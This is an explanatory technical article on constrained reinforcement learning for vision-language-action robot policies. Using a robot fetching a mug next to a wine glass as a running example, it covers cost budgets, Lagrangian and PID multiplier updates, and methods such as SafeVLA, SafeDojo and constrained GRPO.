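# Constrained reinforcement learning for safety in vision-language-action robot policies

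## Robot action policies, costs and constrained decision problems

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large pretrained neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Constrained reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, giving it a reward for doing its task and a separate cost for each safety violation, and requires it to keep that cost under a limit. Researchers have begun to apply it to VLAs because a robot arm that follows instructions well can still hit people and furniture, crush what it holds, or reach into areas it should stay out of.

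Suppose a person tells a robot arm to fetch a mug from a table. A wine glass stands a few centimetres to one side of the mug, and the person does not want the glass broken.

### Learning to act by imitation

A VLA is a policy, a rule that chooses the robot's next action from what it observes. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical one, built at the company Physical Intelligence. It takes in two or three camera images, the words of the instruction and the angles of the robot's joints, and it outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the policy produces all at once and the robot executes in order. A π0 chunk holds 50 actions, and the robot can execute up to 50 a second, so one chunk covers at least a second of movement. More recent designs keep this outline. *Rho* (2026), for example, also maps camera views, an instruction and the robot's state to a chunk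 of future actions. Chunks affect safety. If the robot executes all 50 actions before it takes in a new image, and the thirtieth swings the wrist into the wine glass, the policy gets no new observation in time to correct the movement.

Most of a VLA's skill comes from imitation. Black and colleagues used about 10,000 hours of their own demonstrations, covering 68 tasks on seven robot set-ups, together with a public collection of data from 22 robots. After this broad pretraining comes fine-tuning, which is further training of the same network, here on smaller and cleaner data for one demanding job such as folding laundry. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, write the usual imitation loss as

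$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{\text{demonstrations}} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, q)$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $q$ the instruction, $a_t$ the action that the demonstrator took and $\pi_\theta$ the policy with its adjustable weights $\theta$. The loss falls as the policy gives higher probability to the demonstrator's actions. π0 has a different loss with the same aim. Training mixes random noise into a demonstrated chunk, and the network learns the direction that leads from the noise back to the chunk; at run time it starts from pure noise and follows that direction in ten small steps. In neither case does the wine glass have any special standing. A gripper two centimetres too far towards the glass and a gripper two centimetres too far away from it can be equally wrong.

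Imitation is still the main way to train and adapt these models, according to *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026). In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for going beyond it. First, errors compound, because a small mistake takes the robot into a scene slightly unlike any in the data, where its next action is a little worse, and so on. Second, a policy that imitates people can at best match their performance. *WISE* (2026) adds that collecting varied, high-quality demonstrations for every new task is expensive.

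Reinforcement fine-tuning instead has the robot attempt whole tasks, records each attempt step by step as a rollout, and moves the policy towards the actions that turned out better than expected. In Amin and colleagues' method, people label each rollout a success or a failure, and a second network learns to predict how far the robot is from finishing. The VLA then trains on all the data, good and bad, with each action tagged to show whether it helped. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled hourly completions and roughly halved the failure rate. The team also ran one policy making espresso for 13 hours straight.

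### What a task reward leaves out

The reward used for those results is −1 at every step before the last. At the last step, it is 0 if the rollout succeeded and a large negative number, $-C_{\text{fail}}$, if it failed.

In the mug example, suppose the arm reaches straight across, brushes the glass for three steps, knocks it over and delivers the mug after 80 steps, for a total reward of −80. A second rollout goes round the glass, takes 100 steps and scores −100. Training on this reward therefore favours the rollout that breaks the glass.

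Developers can build some safety into the definition of success. For the espresso task, Amin and colleagues counted dropping the filter holder or spilling the coffee as a failure. This works for harms that developers anticipate and are willing to count as failure of the whole attempt, but it gives the same score to an attempt that cracks a glass and one in which the robot never finds the mug.

In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a version of their policy tuned only for task completion put an object into a pot but hit an obstacle placed between the two. *SafeDojo* (2026) introduces a method for training VLAs inside a learned video simulator and compares it with several others, averaging results over many tasks on a simulated tabletop benchmark with obstacles near the target. The starting policy had a success rate of 52.12 per cent and a safe success rate, the share of rollouts that finish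 the task without any violation, of 39.00 per cent. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the task reward raised these figures to 54.12 and 39.88 per cent. Both before and after this training, about a quarter of the successful rollouts included a collision.

A task reward can still help with safety. Another reward-only method in the same comparison, which also trains in a learned simulator, reached 44.88 per cent safe success. Collisions often make the task fail by jolting the grasp or pushing the target away, and in those cases a reward for finishing the task also discourages collisions. But the wine glass can fall over without getting in the way of the mug, so the task reward may not discourage knocking it over.

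### Costs and the constrained decision problem

The alternative is to record harm separately. A cost is a number, kept apart from the task reward, that registers a violation at a given step. For the mug, with an arbitrary force limit of 20 newtons:

| Signal | Value at step *t* |
|---|---|
| Reward | −1 before the last step; at the last step 0 if the robot has delivered the mug, $-C_{\text{fail}}$ if not |
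| Glass cost | 1 if the arm or the mug touches the glass, otherwise 0 |
| Force cost | 1 if the gripper presses on anything with more than 20 newtons, otherwise 0 |
| Workspace cost | 1 if any part of the arm is outside the permitted area, otherwise 0 |

A rollout's cumulative cost is the sum of all its cost units. The direct reach across the table has a cumulative cost of 3, and the detour has a cumulative cost of 0. These counts may not be a fair measure of damage, since a three-step graze and a three-step shove get the same value in the glass column.

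A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) puts the two kinds of signal into one problem. Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name is the standard reference. The aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over rollouts of the policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less. The limit $d$ is the cost budget. With several costs, as in the table, each can have its own budget, and the policy has to stay within every budget.

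The formula limits an average over rollouts. If $d = 0.3$ for the glass and we ignore discounting, a policy that grazes the glass for three steps in one rollout out of ten meets the budget, and so does a policy that leans on it for thirty steps in one rollout out of a hundred. Discounting also gives later harm less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a contact at step 100 counts for only about 0.37 as much as a contact at the start, even though it does the same damage.

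*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the reward depend on the instruction but defines the costs as functions of the state and action alone. This works when a robot must fetch a mug without breaking a glass, since the glass is fragile whatever the robot is fetching, but it would need some care if the robot were asked for the glass. The cost budget is also a matter of judgement. *SafeVLA* sets it at 20 per cent of the final cost of a policy trained only on the task, so the limit is relative to that policy's cost and not to any standard of acceptable damage.

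When the number of states is finite and the effects of every action are known, linear programming solves a CMDP exactly. Neither condition holds for a robot that works from camera images. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) applied the framework to neural network policies with an algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. Each step uses fresh rollouts to estimate how a change of weights would affect reward and cost. The algorithm then picks the change with the largest predicted gain in reward among those that keep the predicted cost within $d$ and the new policy close to the old one. If no such change exists, it takes a step that only lowers the cost.

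Achiam and colleagues also proved a limit on how far one idealised step can overshoot the budget, namely

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted distance between the old and new policies and $\epsilon$ is the largest shift in expected cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any one state. The guarantee is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the factor in front of $\epsilon$ is about 1,400. In simulation the algorithm did much better than that and kept costs close to the limit, but it was steering simple bodies such as a point mass and a four-legged "ant", with networks of two small layers. π0 has 3.3 billion parameters. SafeVLA and SafeDojo both take a lighter route, a weight on cost that rises while the policy is over budget and falls otherwise.

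### Three simpler ways to add safety

The simplest alternative to constrained reinforcement learning is to discard every demonstration with a collision and imitate the rest. The starting policy in the SafeDojo comparison was trained this way and reached 52.12 per cent success and 39.00 per cent safe success. Filtering may fall short because, as Black and colleagues note, mistakes are rare in high-quality data, so a model trained only on such data does not learn to recover from them. A robot that has drifted towards the glass, for instance, needs examples of backing away, and a clean data set may contain few. The SafeDojo comparison did not include an otherwise identical policy trained on unfiltered demonstrations, so how much the filtering helped is unknown.

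Preference training goes a step further and learns from bad rollouts as well as good ones. In GRAPE, the policy first produces many attempts at each task. A vision-language model splits each task into stages and a language model writes cost functions for them, for example for coming too close to an obstacle. Each rollout then gets a score with three weighted parts: low stage costs, the probability that the policy itself assigns to the rollout, and whether the task succeeded. The procedure pairs the top-scoring rollouts with the bottom-scoring ones and minimises

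$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g(\zeta_w) - g(\zeta_l))\big)\big], \qquad g(\zeta) = \log \pi_\theta(\zeta) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta)$$

where $g(\zeta)$ measures how much more likely the training has made a rollout $\zeta$, $\zeta_w$ is the preferred rollout of a pair, $\zeta_l$ the rejected one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the policy before this training, $\beta$ a scaling constant and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The effect is to make preferred rollouts more likely, and rejected ones less likely, than they were under the old policy.

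With the costs set to emphasise safety, the collision rate fell from 66.5 to 46.0 per cent in simulation and from 53.33 to 29.84 per cent on a real robot, and task success rose in both settings. In simulation, the version tuned for task completion succeeded more often than the safety version, at 42.5 against 37.0 per cent, but it collided in 59.5 per cent of rollouts.

Still, a robot that collides in 30 or 46 per cent of its attempts is far from safe, and the method has no threshold for deciding when to stop. It only ranks rollouts against each other, so if every attempt at the mug touches the glass, the gentlest one can still become the example to follow. Depending on the weights, an attempt that delivers the mug but breaks the glass may rank above one that is careful but fails to deliver it.

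The formulation most similar to a CMDP is a fixed penalty, which subtracts cost from reward with a weight $\lambda$ chosen in advance, so that the policy maximises $r_t - \lambda c_t$. In the earlier example of two rollouts, the direct reach scores $-80 - 3\lambda$ and the detour scores −100, so the detour scores higher only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 6.7. If the furniture were moved so that the detour took 130 steps, the threshold would rise to about 16.7. A very large weight can also discourage the policy from attempting the task. Early in training, when the policy still bumps the glass on most attempts, the best-scoring behaviour it can find may be to leave the mug where it is and accept the penalty for failure.

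Achiam and colleagues saw both effects in one task, in which a simulated ant earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost for leaving a safe zone. The ant incurred very high costs when the penalty weight was 1 and never learned to earn any reward when it was 5. With a budget, the designer doesn't have to search for a weight, but instead sets $d$ to the amount of contact that is tolerable, and training finds the corresponding weight.

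An adaptive weight does not always have a large advantage over a fixed one. SafeVLA's adaptive weight beat every fixed weight that met the same cost limit. But in a test on a single task, freezing SafeDojo's adaptive weight lowered safe success only from 48 to 46 per cent and raised plain task success from 60 to 68 per cent.

Researchers who accept the constrained formulation use it in four different ways. The first approach limits the average total cost with an adaptive penalty. The second corrects the policy only in states where safety is in doubt, and the third limits the worst outcomes instead of the average. In the fourth, the policy pursues its task until a safety critic, a learned estimate of coming violations, indicates that an action is risky, and then a recovery policy takes over. Researchers disagree about whether the costs measure real harm, whether language models can supply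 them, how much safety reduces task success, and whether safe behaviour carries over to a new scene.

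## Limiting average total cost with an adaptive penalty

Limiting the average cumulative cost over all rollouts is the approach closest to the original constrained decision problem. The designer sets a single budget $d$, and training raises or lowers a penalty on cost until the policy's average cost is within that budget.

Much of the method's appeal is practical. It learns from the rewards and costs of rollouts, so nobody has to model the physics of the robot and its surroundings. The policy update is ordinary policy-gradient training, so existing code for fine-tuning large networks needs few changes. Zhang and colleagues gave similar reasons for using it in SafeVLA, noting that it needs only first-order gradients and assumes nothing about the dynamics or the form of the state, which suits a policy that works from raw camera images. More elaborate methods had not clearly done better, either.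 *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) cites a comparison on simulated robots in which simple adaptive penalties matched or beat Constrained Policy Optimization, without the slow search that algorithm runs at every step.

### From a budget to an adaptive weight

Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the average reward that a policy collects per rollout and $J_C(\pi)$ for its average cost. The Lagrangian combines them in one expression,

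$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. Imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks $\lambda$ to make this expression as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive and the opponent can push the value down without limit by raising $\lambda$. If the policy is within budget, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves plain $J_R$. A policy that does as well as possible against this opponent is therefore the best policy within the budget:

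$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) \;=\; \max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Training works in the opposite order, with the minimum on the outside. For any given $\lambda$ the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, so maximising over policies is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r_t - \lambda c_t$. That leaves the search for the right $\lambda$. The slope of the Lagrangian in $\lambda$ is $-(J_C - d)$, and a step downhill gives the update

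$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $\hat{J}_C$ is the average cost of the latest batch of rollouts. The outer maximum stops the multiplier from turning negative, which would pay the policy for violations.

In the mug example, the direct reach scored −80 with three units of cost and the detour scored −100 with none, so the two come out level when $\lambda$ is about 6.7. Suppose the budget is 0.3, the step size is 2, the multiplier starts at 0 and the policy at first always reaches straight across. Ignoring discounting, four updates might go like this:

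| Update | Measured cost | Change in multiplier | New multiplier | Direct reach, after penalty | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2 × (3.0 − 0.3) = +5.4 | 5.4 | −96.2 | −100 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2 × (3.0 − 0.3) = +5.4 | 10.8 | −112.4 | −100 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2 × (1.2 − 0.3) = +1.8 | 12.6 | −117.8 | −100 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 2 × (0.0 − 0.3) = −0.6 | 12.0 | −116.0 | −100 |

After the first update, the direct reach still scores higher than the detour, so the policy keeps touching the glass. After the second, the detour scores higher and the policy starts to change. It goes round the glass in 60 per cent of rollouts at the third measurement and in all of them by the fourth.

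With a tight budget, the penalty rises fast and falls slowly. Measured cost can exceed this budget by 2.7 units but fall short of it by only 0.3, so the multiplier climbs past 6.7 in two updates and then takes nine more to fall back below that level.

### What duality theory guarantees

Swapping the maximum and the minimum can change the optimal value, and the difference is called the duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proved that this gap is zero for a general class of policies, even though the problem is not convex and many non-convex problems have a gap. The usual side condition, as in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026), is a Slater-type condition, which essentially requires that some policy stay strictly under the budget.

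The mug example shows why the theorem holds and where it can fail. A policy that reaches straight across in one rollout out of ten has an average cost of 0.3 and an average score of −98. For the other order, when $\lambda$ is 6.7, both routes score −100 after the penalty, and adding back $\lambda d = 2$ gives −98 again, so there is no gap. If the policy must always take the same route, the best it can do within the budget is the detour, at −100, while the other calculation still gives −98. The gap is then 2, because this smaller class of policies excludes mixtures of the two routes.

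A neural network can also represent only some policies. For sufficiently rich networks the duality gap is approximately zero, according to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, which also cautions that the theory does not make the problem solvable in every case. The theorem assumes the best policy for each value of $\lambda$, but in practice training takes a few gradient steps and then changes $\lambda$ again. Proofs that this alternation converges have relied on updating $\lambda$ more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues observed that training can then produce many policies that exceed the cost budget before the penalty takes full effect.

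The guarantee also covers only one set of dynamics. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example where a transition probability is known only to within a range. The duality gap in this example is nonzero, and it closes when the range shrinks to a single value. A team that wants one budget to hold both in a simulator and on a real arm has a problem more like this one.

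Where the gap is zero, the result also supports the rival approach of a fixed penalty, since the constrained and weighted problems have the same set of best trade-offs. A designer who knew that the right weight was 6.7 could have set it in advance. Even then, the weight would not determine the policy, because at 6.7 every mixture of the two routes gets the same score, including the one that always touches the glass. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes finding the best multipliers as a "relatively simple task", but the usual method has a well-known defect.

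### Why the multiplier oscillates

In many training runs, the cost swings above and below the budget instead of settling. Stooke and colleagues traced this to how the multiplier is updated. The multiplier is a running total of past excess cost, an approach control engineers call integral control. It keeps rising while the cost is above the budget, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the budget and no longer needs to be reduced. The cost then falls too low, the multiplier slowly decreases, and the cost climbs again. In their plots, the cost and multiplier curves are a quarter of a cycle apart, as they would be for a badly tuned integral controller.

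The algebra makes the same point. Let $x$ stand for the policy's weights, $f(x)$ for the negative of its reward and $g(x)$ for its excess cost, and treat training as continuous:

$$\dot{x} = -\nabla f - \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \dot{\lambda} = \alpha\, g$$

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot{x} + A\,\dot{x} + \alpha\, g\,\nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g$$

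This is the equation of a spring with friction. The last term pulls the policy towards the limit, and $A$ is the friction. A larger step size $\alpha$ stiffens the spring but adds no friction. If the multiplier also responds to how fast the excess is changing, so that $\dot{\lambda} = \alpha g + \beta \dot{g}$, the friction becomes $A + \beta\,\nabla g \nabla g^{\top}$, and the added term never reduces it.

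In discrete training this becomes a PID rule, after the proportional, integral and derivative terms of a standard industrial controller:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\, D\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current excess $\hat{J}_C - d$, $I$ is the running total of the excess (never below zero), and $D$ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. Each constant sets the strength of one term. With $K_P = K_D = 0$, the rule is essentially the ordinary update.

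In the mug example with $K_I = 2$, $K_P = 2$ and $K_D = 0$, the first measurement alone sets the multiplier to 10.8, so the detour scores higher after one update instead of two. If the measured cost then falls to 1.2 and then to 0, as before, the multiplier drops to 9.0 and then to 6.0. At the same stage, the ordinary rule left it at 12.0, far above the 6.7 at which the two routes score equally.

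Stooke and colleagues tested the rule on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots, from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints, move towards goals past randomly placed hazards. The ordinary update produced oscillation or a slow-settling overshoot in most of the environments. The proportional term damped the oscillation in a hard task for the four-legged robot at each of four budgets from 50 to 200. A larger integral step also removed the oscillation, but it made the penalty swing between extremes, and the robots earned less reward.

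*Saute RL* (2022), however, found no significant difference between the PID rule and the ordinary one on similar tasks, even after considerable tuning. With a simulated car, the PID version had a lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher cost at the 99th percentile (83 against 64).

Two more details from Stooke and colleagues matter for large policies. A large multiplier makes the whole gradient large, which can destabilise the network, so they divide the combined objective by $1 + \lambda$. The weights on reward and cost then always sum to 1. At $\lambda = 1$ each gets half, and at $\lambda = 9$ the cost gets 90 per cent. The right multiplier also depends on the units of reward and cost. If the mug task's reward were −0.1 per step instead of −1, the two routes would score equally at a multiplier of 0.67, and a start value or step size tuned for the old reward would be ten times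 too large.

### SafeVLA

SafeVLA (Peking University, NeurIPS 2025) applies this recipe, with few changes, to a pretrained robot policy called SPOC. SPOC is a transformer for a mobile robot with an arm, and it learned by imitating millions of frames of expert behaviour in simulated houses. It receives an instruction and images from two cameras, one facing the direction of travel and one facing the arm. At each step it picks one of 20 actions, such as moving the base 20 centimetres, turning it by 6 or 30 degrees, shifting the arm by 2 or 10 centimetres, or picking something up. This makes SPOC a simpler case than π0, which outputs a chunk of continuous movements at once.

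Zhang and colleagues train it on three tasks: finding an object in a house, picking one up, and fetching one, which combines the other two. The scenes come from a stock of 150,000 generated interiors and 800,000 three-dimensional objects. Code running alongside the simulator checks five conditions:

| Violation | What the code looks for | Step that takes the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | A collision where little of the floor around the robot is reachable | The step of the collision |
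| Dangerous equipment | Contact with anything on a list of hazards, which includes handsaws and grenades | The step of the contact |
| Blind spot | A collision with an object that is out of view now but appeared in recent images | The last step of the sequence |
| Fragile collection | Disturbance of an item in a dense cluster of movable objects | The last step of the sequence |
| Critical point | Movement of an object that was already unstable, which the simulator finds by giving each object a tiny push | The last step of the sequence |

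Each violation adds a cost of 1. When a violation involves a sequence of steps, assigning its cost to the last step is simple, but the mistake may have come earlier. If a robot turns away from a chair and backs into it 20 steps later, the cost is recorded on impact. With SafeVLA's settings (a discount of 0.99 and a further smoothing factor of 0.95 when estimating how good an action was), about $0.94^{20}$, or 29 per cent, of the blame reaches the turn directly. Whether the turn receives more of the blame depends on whether a second network, which predicts future cost, learns to predict the collision sooner. Zhang and colleagues list better assignment of blame as future work.

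The policy update is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. For each action in a rollout, PPO estimates an advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the average from that situation, and it computes the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid o)}$$

of the action's probability under the new and old policies. It raises $\rho$ for actions with positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, and it clips $\rho$ to a narrow band, here 0.9 to 1.1, so that no single update changes the policy much. SafeVLA computes one advantage for reward and another for cost. It maximises the reward part minus $\lambda$ times the cost part, divided by $1 + \lambda$. Since SPOC chooses from a list of 20 actions, the network outputs the probability of each one directly, and $\rho$ is easy to compute.

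On the object-finding task, task-only training reached a cost of 11.6 per rollout, so SafeVLA's budget, set at 20 per cent of that, is about 2.3 violations. The multiplier starts at 0.001 with a step size of 0.035. The base policy's cost on this task was about 13.5, so under the published rule the first update would add roughly $0.035 \times (13.5 - 2.3) \approx 0.39$ to the multiplier. Three such updates would take it past 1, where cost is weighted more heavily than reward. Training runs for 15 million steps on the finding and picking-up tasks and 25 million on fetching, or about 3,700 and 6,100 updates if each of the 32 parallel simulators supplies 128 steps per update.

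The training curves for the finding task fit this arithmetic. Average cost falls below the budget within about a million steps, or some 250 updates, and stays there. Success rises quickly over the same period and then more slowly, while the multiplier takes much longer to settle. Zhang and colleagues also tried the PID rule, but there is little reason to prefer it here. It lowered the cost of the finding task slightly, from 1.85 to 1.64, and raised the cost of the picking-up task from 0.37 to 2.27.

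The CMDP formula allows a separate budget for each kind of violation, but the SafeVLA loss adds the five costs together and uses a single multiplier. Bumping into a chair and touching a gas canister therefore count against the same budget, and a policy can stay within it by cutting whichever violation is common and easy to avoid. The breakdown by category suggests that something like this happened. Compared with task-only training, total cost fell from 12.0 to 1.8, mostly through fewer corner and blind-spot collisions, but contact with dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065 per rollout. Both figures are small and the difference may be noise, but a separate budget would have limited that category directly.

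The effect of limiting average cost also depends on the training scenes. When the team ran the same algorithm in simple one-room scenes without the risky arrangements, the resulting policy had a cost of 5.01, nearly three times that of the full version. A cost budget discourages only the violations that occur during training, so someone has to build scenes in which they occur.

### Policies that do not output action probabilities

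PPO's ratio needs the probability of an action under two versions of the policy. Networks that choose among discrete actions provide it, and so do networks that output the mean and spread of a bell curve. Flow-matching VLAs such as π0, which turn random noise $A^0$ into an action chunk $A^1$ by following a learned direction $v_\theta$, do not. The probability density of that chunk is

$$\log p(A^1) = \log p(A^0) - \int_0^1 \operatorname{div} v_\theta(A^\tau, o)\, d\tau$$

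where the divergence measures how much the flow spreads out or squeezes together around the path. A chunk of 50 actions with seven numbers each has 350 dimensions, and an exact divergence needs a derivative in every one of them at every step of the path. *PolicyFlow*, a method covered in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), estimates the divergence from random projections instead. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *π_RL*, add that with only a few steps along the path the calculation is inaccurate anyway. They also note that a flow policy follows a fixed path once it has drawn its starting noise, which leaves reinforcement learning without the trial and error that it needs.

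They deal with both problems by adding noise along the path. In the version they call Flow-Noise, each small step becomes a draw from a bell curve,

$$A^{\tau+\delta} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^\tau, o),\; \sigma^2\big)$$

with a spread $\sigma$ that a small extra network learns. The probability of the whole path is now a product of bell-curve probabilities, which is exact and cheap to compute, and PPO uses it in place of the probability of the final chunk. After training, the team discards the noise network and the policy goes back to following a fixed path. Their other version, Flow-SDE, replaces the path with a random one that has the same distribution of actions at every stage in theory. To save computation, it makes only one randomly chosen step of each path random and leaves the others fixed.

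Flow Policy Optimization (FPO) dispenses with the probability altogether. It was introduced in *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025), and *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) writes its substitute for the ratio as

$$\hat{\rho} = \exp\big(\hat{L}_{\text{old}}(a) - \hat{L}_{\text{new}}(a)\big)$$

where $\hat{L}(a)$ is the ordinary flow-matching training loss on the action that the robot actually took. FPO mixes noise into that action and measures how well each version of the network points back to it, using the same noise for both. If the old loss is 0.50 and the new loss is 0.45, the ratio is $e^{0.05} \approx 1.05$, so the new policy counts as about 5 per cent more likely to take the action. The justification, as *ReFPO* (2026) sets it out, is that the suitably weighted loss estimates a lower bound on the log-probability, with its sign reversed and up to a constant.

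FPO's substitute for the true ratio is biased when estimated from few draws of noise, and FPO uses only a few in practice. With a single draw, the estimate is too high on average. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) presents FPO++, an updated version that works on real-world robot tasks.

Both methods maximise reward alone. A cost budget could be added by subtracting $\lambda$ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage before either method uses it, but this would create two difficulties. First, Chen and colleagues treat a chunk as one step and add up the rewards inside it. A cost handled the same way would penalise all 50 actions for a collision at the thirtieth, including the actions that came after it. Second, under Flow-Noise the multiplier would respond to collisions by the noisy training policy, whereas the robot would later run the noiseless one. The noiseless policy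 may well collide less often, but its cost would need to be measured separately. SafeVLA and SafeDojo both fine-tune policies that output discrete actions, so neither needs a noise network or a substitute for the ratio. SafeVLA's policy also picks one action at a time, so it has no chunks to spread a cost over. SafeDojo's policy outputs chunks of eight actions, and every action in a rollout receives the same penalty for a collision, whether the action came before or after the contact.

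### SafeDojo

A policy trained this way learns to avoid collisions by colliding during training, which is acceptable in a simulator but expensive on a real arm. *SafeDojo*, from June 2026, runs the rollouts in a learned video model instead. This requires a dynamics model, which the approach above does not, but it reduces unsafe experience. One SafeVLA run on a suite of four tabletop tasks accumulated 4,282 unsafe rollouts, while SafeDojo used 750 for the same suite, all recorded beforehand in simulation.

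The video model is Wan 2.2, a 14-billion-parameter generator, which the team fine-tuned on 1,500 simulated rollouts per suite, half of them with collisions. It takes recent frames, the instruction and a proposed chunk of eight actions, and predicts the next eight frames. The policy then proposes another chunk from the predicted frames, and this repeats for up to 240 steps on most tasks. Errors build up because the model keeps working from its own predictions. To make it more tolerant of poor input, the team occasionally froze the conditioning frames during training.

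Two small networks score each imagined rollout. The success head looks at every predicted frame and estimates whether the robot has completed the task, and the reward is the average of those estimates. The contact head receives the video model's internal summary of the scene and the proposed chunk, before the model has generated that chunk's frames, and outputs a probability of hitting the obstacle at each of the eight steps. The cost of a rollout is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities:

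$$c = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{\text{16 highest}} p_{\text{contact}}$$

Averaging over the worst 16 steps keeps a brief collision from being diluted by 240 mostly harmless steps, but the result is not a total. A rollout costs 1 whether contact is certain for 16 steps or for 160. With a budget of $d = 0.2$, the three-step brush against the wine glass would pass, because three steps of certain contact and no other risk cost 3/16, or 0.19. A group of 16 rollouts would also pass if three knocked the glass about for any length of time and the other 13 stayed clear. SafeDojo calls this cost a surrogate and states that meeting the budget on it does not show that the deployed policy meets the original constraint.

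The contact head ranks steps well. On held-out data, its ROC-AUC was 97.0, 94.6, 92.7 and 91.3 per cent on the four task suites, with the lowest figure on the longest tasks. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen step with contact scores higher than a randomly chosen step without it, so it does not measure whether a score of 0.2 means a 20 per cent chance of contact. Halving every score would leave the ROC-AUC unchanged but halve the measured cost, so a policy that was over budget might then be within it. Taking the 16 highest scores also tends to select steps where the head has overestimated the risk.

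The policy update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without PPO's value-predicting network. It samples 16 rollouts from the same starting scene and scores each by how far it lies above or below the group average, in units of the group's standard deviation. SafeDojo does this separately for reward and cost and then combines them:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} \;-\; \lambda\, \frac{c_i - \text{mean}(c)}{\text{std}(c)}$$

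### Why the order of normalisation matters

The separate normalisation of reward and cost follows Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They show that computing a combined score $r_i - \lambda c_i$ for each rollout and normalising that instead changes the meaning of the multiplier $\lambda$. If $\sigma_r$, $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_s$ are the standard deviations of the reward, the cost and the combined score, the weight becomes $\lambda \sigma_c / \sigma_s$ on the normalised cost and $\sigma_r / \sigma_s$ on the normalised reward.

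Suppose $\lambda = 0.2$ and rewards within a group vary by 0.05. In a scene where costs vary by 0.3, the cost counts 1.2 times as much as the reward ($0.2 \times 0.3 / 0.05$). In a scene where costs vary by 0.02, it counts 0.08 times as much. The cost's relative weight therefore differs fifteenfold between the two scenes under the same multiplier, and changing the multiplier also changes the common denominator $\sigma_s$. Normalising rewards and costs separately gives the cost one fifth of the reward's weight in both scenes.

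Girgis and colleagues tested normalising the scores before and after combining them, with constraints on how often a violation may occur. In a grid world with lava tiles and a battery that runs down, the limit was 1 per cent for each of two violations. Normalising the combined score pushed both rates close to zero early in training and kept them there, while normalising separately let them rise towards the limit. The team prefers the second outcome because the policy uses the violation rate it is allowed. The first looks preferable for safety, but its main drawback is that the extra caution comes from the normalisation and not from a limit anyone chose.

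In a driving benchmark, the policy fell short of its constraints instead. The team fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan routes and required 99 per cent compliance with rules against at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. The starting model stayed in the drivable area in 78.9 per cent of ordinary scenes. Normalising the combined score raised this to 88.7 per cent, and separate normalisation raised it to 92.8 per cent. Neither version met the 99 per cent target for the drivable area or for collisions. A PPO version with an adaptive multiplier and its own value-predicting network avoided at-fault collisions in 98.6 per cent of the same scenes, compared with 95.7 per cent for separate normalisation, but made less progress along the route. An adaptive multiplier can therefore still leave a policy short of its constraint,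 and GRPO, though simpler than PPO, can avoid fewer collisions.

Separate normalisation has its own side effects. A group whose costs run from 0.00 to 0.01 produces cost advantages as large as those of a group whose costs run from 0 to 1, so training pushes the policy as hard to avoid a negligible risk as a serious one. If all 16 rollouts hit the glass equally hard, the cost term is zero and the policy gets no signal to avoid the glass. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that the normalised update does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective, so the duality theorem no longer applies to the objective that training optimises.

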